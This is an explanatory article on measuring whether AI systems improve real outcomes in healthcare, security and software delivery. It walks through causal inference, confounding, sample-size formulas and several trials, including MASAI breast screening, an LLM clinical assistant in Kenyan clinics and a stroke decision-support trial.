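# Outcome metrics for AI in healthcare, security and software delivery

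## What an outcome measure is and what it must be compared with

An outcome measure is a count or rate of events that matter in themselves, such as deaths and failed treatments in a hospital, breaches of a computer network, or outages at a company that runs software. Healthcare, security and software delivery all now use artificial intelligence in daily work. Some of the systems are predictive models, which compute, for example, a patient's risk of returning to hospital or the chance that a login is hostile. Others are large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and program code. Developers usually publish the accuracy of these systems on tests, but hospitals, firms and regulators also need to know whether using them reduced deaths or service failures.

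Showing whether AI changed an outcome requires measuring that outcome and comparing it with what would have happened without the AI. Many studies don't measure the outcome at all. The review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covered 20 studies of AI that reads medical images at the point of care. Three reported only accuracy, 13 reported measures such as time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did on the AI's advice. None measured patients' health, although one enrolled 30,405 people.

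### Structure, process and outcome

The vocabulary comes from medicine, where the physician Avedis Donabedian introduced it in a 1966 paper. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, as *The Milbank Quarterly* titled its 2005 reprint, divides the ways of judging care into three categories. Structure is the setting, which includes equipment, staff qualifications and the way an institution organises and pays for its work. Process is what clinicians do, from taking a history to choosing a treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient in terms of recovery, restored function and survival.

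Structure, such as whether a hospital owns an AI system and has a committee to oversee it, is the easiest to record, but its link to process and outcomes is often not well established. Process shows whether staff applied what experts at the time regarded as good care. Measuring it depends on records, which can be wrong. Donabedian cited a hospital whose pathologist had reported hyperplasia, an overgrowth of tissue, in 60 to 65% of uterine samples; a researcher who checked put the true figure at 5 to 8%. Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care, but they also have limits. Many things besides care affect them, some take decades to appear, and a bad outcome does not show which part of the care was at fault.

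A process measure tracks how people did the work, such as whether they recorded correct diagnoses, handled alerts or shipped software changes. A substitute measure, which medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, stands in for an outcome that is harder to observe, as blood pressure does for strokes. Donabedian described means and ends as an "unbroken chain" in which each intermediate end is the means to the next. A substitute is a point on that chain that people accept in place of the end, and only studies that measure both can show whether they are right to do so.

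### From an accurate model to an event

An accurate output from an AI system affects events in the world when a person uses the output, it changes that person's decision, and the decision changes what happens. Any of these steps can fail. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the correctness of the immediate output a first-order effect and the longer-term consequences of use second-order effects. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, measure first-order effects.

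*AI Monitoring*, a post by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual threshold for ranking patients by risk, yet most of the patients it flagged did not return. IHI expects a care team to start ignoring alerts if it gets ten a week and only one or two are right. Clinicians may also decline to act on an alert. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* cites work by Wright and colleagues in which software identified 4.6 times more missing diagnoses than standard care, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts. Even when AI changes a decision, the patient may be no better off. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten evaluations of AI in routine practice.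 Some reported more diagnoses or better care processes, but neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients showed a benefit from the AI.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, compared how well LLMs identify medical conditions on their own with how well people identify them using LLMs. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, and randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs or to whatever source they would normally use at home. Working alone, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the group without them. In the transcripts, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms, and people then often failed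 to include the right suggestion in their answer. The models date from 2024 and the participants were acting out a case, so the size of the gap may differ for newer systems or for people who are really ill.

A security team can lose a detector's benefit at the same points. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hostile events on a network and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a day with 100,000 events, ten of them hostile, it raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The analysts cannot open them all and may never read the nine true ones. An analyst who opens a true alert may mistake the activity for a colleague's late-night maintenance and close it. Another may disconnect the infected laptop at once, but after the intruder has already copied a password and moved on to a server.

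Software maintainers, who decide what changes enter a program, may reject AI-written code that passes its tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how often this happens on SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark in which AI systems repair real faults in open-source programs and an automatic grader tests the result. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) alongside human-written ones, without knowing which came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before, so METR scaled the results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The AI systems, the newest of which dated from late 2025, had one attempt each and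 no chance to revise. Even a good change that is merged may not improve outcomes, because the team may hold it for the same monthly release as before, or the fault it fixes may never have caused an outage.

### The effect of a deployment

Suppose that 40 patients die on a ward in the year after it adopts an AI system. The number means little until someone sets it beside the number who would have died on that ward, in that year, without the system. Statisticians write the outcome with the AI as Y(1) and the outcome without it as Y(0), a notation that Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. The effect of the deployment is the difference:

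effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

If 46 patients would have died without the AI, the effect is 40 − 46 = −6, or six deaths avoided. The 46 is the counterfactual, Y(0), which nobody can observe because the ward adopted the system. For any one patient, ward or network, only one of the two outcomes can be observed, which Holland (1986) named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Every claim that an AI system helped therefore rests on a comparison with a substitute for Y(0).

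Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing would have changed without the intervention, as we do when we flick a switch and conclude that it turned on the light. The other is to estimate the average effect across many units instead of the effect on a single one. Units that get the AI are used to estimate the average of Y(1), and units that don't are used to estimate the average of Y(0). The difference between these averages estimates the average effect, provided the two groups are comparable.

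A before-and-after comparison uses a ward's deaths last year, before it had the AI, to estimate how many deaths it would have had this year without the AI. But the ward may have hired nurses in between, or had a milder flu season, and data from that ward alone cannot show what this year would have looked like. One method meant to correct for this is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at similar organisations that did not adopt the AI.

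A study also needs to define what "with the AI" and "without the AI" mean. Holland stressed that an effect is always relative to an alternative, and "without the AI" might mean no alarm, an older alarm with fixed rules, or an extra nurse. "With the AI" can vary just as much. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, concluded from nine deployed systems that benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do with it as on how well the model distinguishes sick patients from well ones. A study therefore evaluates the software together with those working arrangements.

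The simple subtraction also assumes that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines break this assumption because a vaccinated person helps protect unvaccinated friends. AI can break it too, because a doctor who learns from the system's advice may also treat the comparison patients differently, which shrinks the measured difference. Researchers often respond with a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns whole groups, such as all patients of one clinician, to AI or no AI.

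### Comparing like with like

A count of events needs a denominator, the number of chances for the event to occur. A team with 15 failed releases out of 300 (5%) has done better than a team with 10 out of 100 (10%). The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. The imaginary detector above is right about 99% of harmless events, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. Both figures are correct, because the first is a share of harmless events and the second is a share of alerts. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, object on these grounds to figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of outputs in which an AI system makes something up), which are rarely reported with an explanation of 11% of what, and for whom.

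Proper rates can still mislead if the groups differ. Confounding is a difference between AI users and non-users, other than the AI, that also affects the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates it with two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a small puncture. The figures are successful treatments:

| | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
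| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the alternative treatment for both small and large kidney stones but worse overall, because doctors had used it for 77% of the large stones, which are harder to treat, and only 24% of the small ones. Similarly, an AI tool will look good if clinicians use it only for easy cases.

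In research on AI, the groups being compared can easily differ in ways that affect the outcome. Taj and colleagues describe a study of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients at five hospitals according to whether a clinician had confirmed the alert. Clinicians may well confirm more readily on a quiet ward, or for a patient with typical symptoms, and either could affect survival regardless of the alert. Analysts can adjust only for recorded differences, so any others still affect the result.

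A selection effect is a distortion caused by differences between the cases studied and those left out. Donabedian noted that one study of New York physicians' records had lost 61% of its original sample, and that the physicians concerned probably kept better records than most. The review by Jain and colleagues includes an AI system that looks for glaucoma in photographs of the eye. It caught 65% of cases, but only 277 of the 414 people recruited had images it could analyse. If eyes that photograph badly are more often diseased, the 65% figure overstates the system's performance.

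Randomization addresses confounding by assigning the AI by chance, so neither a clinician's judgement nor a patient's condition affects who gets it. The groups then tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded. Randomization doesn't guarantee balance in a single trial, a point that *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* lists among the less intuitive results of the theory. One group may by chance get more of the sickest patients. Larger trials make a big imbalance less likely, but they don't prevent the bias that can arise when patients drop out afterwards.

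A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty due to chance as a range of effect sizes that the data are compatible with. It is usually set at the 95% level, which means that if researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Jain and colleagues report two examples, both for odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. With an AI reading of electrocardiograms, doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart pump in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% without it. The odds ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.61, which just excludes 1. With an AI marker for dementia, the odds ratio was 0.84, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with anything from a 37% fall in the odds of a diagnosis to an 11% rise. This second trial did not show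 a benefit, but it did not rule one out. Neither interval accounts for confounding, and a huge set of non-randomized records can yield a very narrow interval around a wrong number.

### Why harm needs its own measures

Studies large enough to detect a benefit are often too small to detect a harm. If none of the 1,000 patients in a trial has a particular injury, the true rate could still be three in 1,000, because at that rate a trial of this size would have no cases about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). Among a million patients, that rate would mean 3,000 injuries.

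Harm can also appear after a study has ended. In breast screening, the key measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that the last screening did not detect and that are diagnosed before the next one. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns that data on interval cancers may take years to collect. Until then, a hospital can count how many women it recalled for further tests, but a system that misses tumours might look good by that measure.

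Sometimes the harm falls on people outside the measured group. A programmer may finish sooner with AI while a colleague spends hours longer checking the code, and a time log that covers only AI users records just the time saved. Schwartz and Waters point out that even a correct output may need substantial checking or rework, and that deployments affect people who don't use the AI. They want evaluators to ask who consistently benefits and who faces new risks.

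An average effect can hide harm to a subgroup, because it is the sum of the subgroup effects, each weighted by the subgroup's share of patients. Suppose an AI system prevents ten deaths per 1,000 among nine-tenths of patients and causes 20 extra deaths per 1,000 among the remaining tenth. The average is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7, or seven deaths avoided per 1,000, and a hospital that looks only at the average will count the system as a success. It can detect the harm only if it records deaths by subgroup and has enough patients in each. Identifying the individual patients who were harmed is harder still, because nobody can observe whether a patient who died would have survived without the AI.

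## Randomized trials that followed patients

Randomization makes two groups comparable, but a trial can show that AI helped patients only if researchers follow them long enough for the outcomes that matter to occur. This takes years in breast screening: the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) recruited 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022, and its main result appeared in January 2026.

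### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings without missing more cancers. At four sites in southwest Sweden, a computer randomly assigned each woman's images to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out.

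In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the AI group. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists switched on these marks only after looking at the images.

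The radiologists still decided whom to recall for further tests, and they often overruled the software. The software flagged 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 38.9% of them. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read, so neither group got the better readers.

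| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, but the reduction in hours may be smaller, because a reading with scores and marks to consider may take longer than one without. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers (interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false positives. The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity is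 the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

These results come from experienced radiologists in one country, using one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards, so the balance of detections and false alarms might differ in a programme that recalls many more.

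### What the interval cancer result established

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so they would accept the AI if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the rate under standard reading. With a standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that margin is about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Accepting that possible loss can be reasonable when the new method has another advantage, and here the AI reduced radiologists' work.

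The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI passed. The trial did not show that the AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends above 1.

Careless conduct can make a non-inferiority trial more likely to succeed by making the two groups more alike. If the software in MASAI had failed for half the women in the AI group, those women would have had standard reading instead, and the AI would have been more likely to pass. The software failed for 342 of 53,052 women, too few to matter.

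ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, announced the result under the headline *MASAI RCT: 12% reduction in interval cancer rate using Transpara* (2026). The 12% comes from the rate ratio of 0.88 and is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The two groups' rates imply about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11 women in a trial of more than 100,000.

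ScreenPoint also reported 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, based on 43 cases against 59. Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively. A confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.08, so this reduction could be due to chance too. MASAI did establish that radiologists can do 44% fewer readings with this system without raising the interval cancer rate by a fifth or more.

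### Interval cancers, deaths and harmless cancers

An interval cancer is bad in itself, because a woman learns she has cancer after a screening that seemed to clear her. Researchers also use interval cancers as a substitute measure for deaths from breast cancer, and Kristina Lång, MASAI's senior author, called them "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*). Interval cancers tend to be invasive and fast-growing, so a programme that catches more of them early should prevent some deaths.

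The number of deaths prevented by reducing interval cancers depends on treatment. Some women with interval cancers will recover anyway, and some with the most aggressive tumours will die even if screening finds them a year sooner. The interval-cancer rate also leaves out slow-growing cancers that a reader misses and the next screening finds at a later stage. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång told AuntMinnie that the team plans to study the next screening round and the long-term number of advanced cancers. MASAI has not yet shown an effect on next-round results, advanced cancers or deaths.

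Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, mostly because screening detected more cancers. In the AI group, sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. With the same 338 detected cancers but 93 interval cancers, as in the other group, it would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%. The increase is limited evidence of benefit, because detecting a cancer that would never have harmed anyone raises sensitivity as much as detecting a deadly one.

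Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the woman by putting her through unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, and had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against six in the other group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I tumours, which usually grow slowly, with 100 in the AI group against 67. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the findings suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That reading is plausible, but tumour types alone cannot confirm it, because nobody can tell from a tissue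 sample what an untreated cancer would have done.

Longer follow-up can largely show whether the AI found cancers earlier or overdiagnosed them. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. If the AI simply found cancers earlier, roughly 65 additional cancers should appear in the standard group over the following years, provided that both groups are screened the same way from then on. If the gap never closed, that would suggest overdiagnosis.

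### An LLM in Kenyan clinics

An LLM that advises on every kind of patient is harder to evaluate than screening software that performs one narrow task, because its effect can't be measured through a single disease. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested such an LLM at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without the LLM, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

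The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read the officer's notes during the consultation without being asked and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. Officers could ignore the advice. An earlier study in the same clinics had linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, but this trial was designed to measure patient outcomes.

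The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the LLM. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, or a safety event, which could be anything from an inappropriate prescription to death. The measure therefore combined patient outcomes with judgements about the quality of care.

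Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the LLM and the adjusted odds of failure were lower, but neither result shows a clear difference. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the LLM group and 29 in the other, a small share of patients but not a negligible number beside about 100 failures in each group.

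The officers' notes did improve. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the LLM as without it. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Part of this gain may reflect only what was written, because officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record. Correct antibiotic use, a closer measure of the care patients received, did not differ clearly between the groups.

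The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in only 284 cases. Much good advice evidently had little effect on care, which helps to explain why patients did no better. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, adds in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better reasoning by the clinician changes little for them.

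### Why the raw and adjusted results point opposite ways

This trial randomized 103 officers rather than its 9,691 patients. With only six or seven officers per clinic, chance left some clinics with far more patients in one group. The Pipeline clinic had 90 patients in the LLM group and 585 in the other, while Zimmerman had 1,088 and 401. If clinics differ in how often treatment fails, these imbalances distort the totals, which could explain why adjustment reversed the result even in a randomized trial.

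The following figures are invented. Clinic A has mostly mild cases, and clinic B has sicker patients. The numbers are treatment failures.

| Invented example | With LLM | Without LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 51 of 3,400 (1.5%) |
| Clinic B | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 48 of 1,600 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 108 of 5,000 (2.2%) | 99 of 5,000 (2.0%) |

The LLM cuts the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic. It still looks worse overall because four-fifths of the patients with the LLM were at clinic B, compared with about a third of those without it. The kidney stone figures show the same reversal, though here the imbalance arose by chance rather than from doctors' choices.

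One way to adjust is to ask what the failure rates would be if both groups had the same mix of clinics. Of the 10,000 invented patients, 44% attended clinic A and 56% clinic B. Applying those shares to each group gives:

with LLM: 0.44 × 1.2% + 0.56 × 2.4% = 1.87%

without LLM: 0.44 × 1.5% + 0.56 × 3.0% = 2.34%

With the LLM, the failure rate was 4.7 per 1,000 patients lower after adjustment, but 1.8 per 1,000 higher in the raw data.

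Agweyu and colleagues used a regression model that allows each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the LLM, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The uneven clinics are a likely reason for the reversal, though differences between officers could also contribute. The adjusted result deserves more weight because it compares patients in more similar circumstances. Its interval includes no effect, so it still doesn't establish that the LLM reduced failures.

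### How many patients a trial needs

The Penda trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and a standard formula shows by how much. For a comparison of two proportions, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the event rate without the AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

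Suppose the LLM reduced treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a fall of a quarter:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 per group

For hospitalization or death, which affected about 0.33% of the Penda patients, take a fall of a fifth, from 0.35% to 0.28%:

n = 7.85 × (0.00349 + 0.00279) / 0.0007² ≈ 100,000 per group

Both figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent of one another. Outcomes for patients of the same officer are not independent, because a careful officer will have fewer failures among all their patients. Trials that randomize clinicians therefore multiply n by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar outcomes are among one clinician's patients. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which with 90 patients per officer corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.006. This design effect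 raises the required sample sizes to about 16,000 and 150,000 patients per group.

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group because its planners wanted to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute its limited precision to fewer failures than they had anticipated, but the failure rate without the LLM was 2.0%, as their sample-size calculation had assumed. The more important problem was the assumption that advice that officers could ignore might halve treatment failures.

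By the same formula, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming the fall in interval cancers seen in MASAI, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

Trials need far fewer patients when the outcome is common. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* is a plan for a trial in Taiwan of software that spots misplaced breathing and feeding tubes in emergency and intensive care. About 28% of the intensive care patients die in hospital, and the planners calculated that 5,450 patients per group would be enough to detect a fall to 25%, including an allowance for clustering. But most of those deaths may be unrelated to misplaced tubes, and the planners expect to reconsider the outcome after a pilot study. They might measure how quickly staff notice a misplaced tube. The software can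 affect this more directly, but it is only a process measure.

### Rare harms and ageing models

Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that LLM assistance "was safe", and report that independent reviewers found no pattern of harm that seemed to come from the tool. Fourteen patients in the LLM group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the LLM cutting the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubling them.

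The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the LLM. Even if they were right every time, the group was too small to rule out a true rate of up to about one serious event caused by the LLM per 1,560 patients. The reviewers could also have been wrong, because deciding whether the advice caused a death means judging what would have happened without it. A 14-day follow-up would also miss, for instance, the harm from a cancer diagnosis that the LLM delayed by several months.

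In their discussion, the researchers warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. Unlike the MASAI researchers, who did so for interval cancers, they had not set a margin for acceptable harm in advance. A trial designed to establish safety would set such a margin first and recruit enough patients to rule out anything worse.

The result will also become less relevant as models change. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to reason better. A newer model could give better advice, or make different mistakes that this trial could not reveal. Better advice might not help patients much, because the panel already approved of 92% of the red-alert advice and officers fully followed less than a fifth of it. A new model would have more room to improve on the cases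 where GPT-4o should have raised an alert but did not, which a review of alerts cannot count. The findings about how officers respond to advice may therefore stay relevant longer than those about the model.

### Trials with fewer strokes and deaths

Some trials have found clear benefits. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports on GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial of 21,603 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. All had been admitted within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. The researchers randomly assigned 38 hospitals to a system that used AI to analyse brain images, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment in line with guidelines. The other 39 continued their usual care.

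Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the AI hospitals and 3.9% in the others had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of vascular disease. That is one fewer event for about every 95 patients treated. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates over time, was 0.74, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.93. The whole interval is below 1, unlike those for interval cancers in MASAI and treatment failure at Penda. The difference persisted at 12 months, at 4.0% against 5.5%. Serious bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots, did not differ significantly between the groups.

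There are reasons to be cautious about the fall of about a quarter in vascular events. Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly between the groups, which a physician rating the trial for McMaster University's evidence service found "slightly anomalous". The hospitals' overall score for following recommended care also rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%. The score may have missed the treatments that mattered most, or the true effect may be nearer the small end of the interval. Staff also knew whether their hospital had the system, which could have affected how they recorded less clear-cut events. Since the hospitals received image analysis and treatment recommendations together, the trial cannot show how much the AI analysis contributed.

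An earlier trial, which Taj and colleagues describe in their review, used death as the main outcome. Its software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and warned the responsible physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The reduction was concentrated among patients whose electrocardiograms the software had classed as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the warnings were responsible. The size of the effect is less certain, because the trial was somewhat small for the effect it found, which makes a significant result more likely to be an overestimate. By the formula above, a trial would need about 12,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, and this one had about 8,000.

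Both trials enrolled hospital patients at considerable risk, and both systems were meant to prompt action on a specific danger. At Penda, most patients would have recovered whatever the officer did. A trial needs more patients to detect a benefit when fewer of them can benefit, so this could explain the difference in results, but two successful trials are too few to show that it does.

### How few devices have such evidence

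Most medical AI reaches the market without a trial of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, meaning a publicly listed trial that followed patients forward in time. Twelve had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a main outcome centred on patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to carry out daily activities. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute measure.

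The shortage is partly because most of the devices were authorized through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to run a new trial, and the older product may never have had one either. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a linked trial.

The count of three probably underestimates how many devices have any evidence on patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified registered trials through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they could miss a trial that a university began after authorization. They also classified each trial by its main outcome, which leaves out any that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome. The figure of 34 trials is also imprecise, since their breakdown lists four as retrospective, meaning that they used existing data. These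 problems are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 1,300 devices. But the researchers did not examine devices without AI, many of which take the same 510(k) route, so the count does not show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other medical equipment.

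## Studies in which different measures of the same care disagree

Most trials of medical AI devices measure substitutes for patient outcomes, and these can lead to the wrong conclusion. One way to check whether they do is to apply several measures to the same care. When researchers did this in Nigeria, the same AI advice looked very helpful by some measures and almost useless by others.

### Accuracy on simulated cases

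Accuracy on simulated cases measures a model's output, the first step in affecting a patient's health. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system combines the diagnoses of several AI agents after a round of debate and checking. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a simulation in which the system had to request evidence about each case, while the researchers estimated what the tests would cost. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

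According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), physicians who worked through the 304 cases were right in 22% of them without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from US emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, but in a hospital, specialists or a team would usually handle cases as hard as those from the journal.

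These scores show that the system can find a diagnosis when it can get accurate information by asking. They cannot show whether it affects health, because it treated no patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that tests of this general kind also leave out the hardest part of the job, dealing with a frightened person who struggles to explain what is wrong.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care. Microsoft is now working with the same hospital on a study of MAI-DxO with current patients.

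### Care plans at two Nigerian clinics

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested LLM advice at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The 21 health workers who took part had a three-year diploma and generally work under a nurse or physician. Each visit followed the same steps:

1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
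2. The LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them.
5. The physician, who by then had the test results, rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which one came after the LLM's advice.

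Nobody carried out the health workers' plans. This protected patients from bad advice, but it also meant that the study could not measure outcomes, so all of its measures are substitutes for them. Each patient had two plans, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison.

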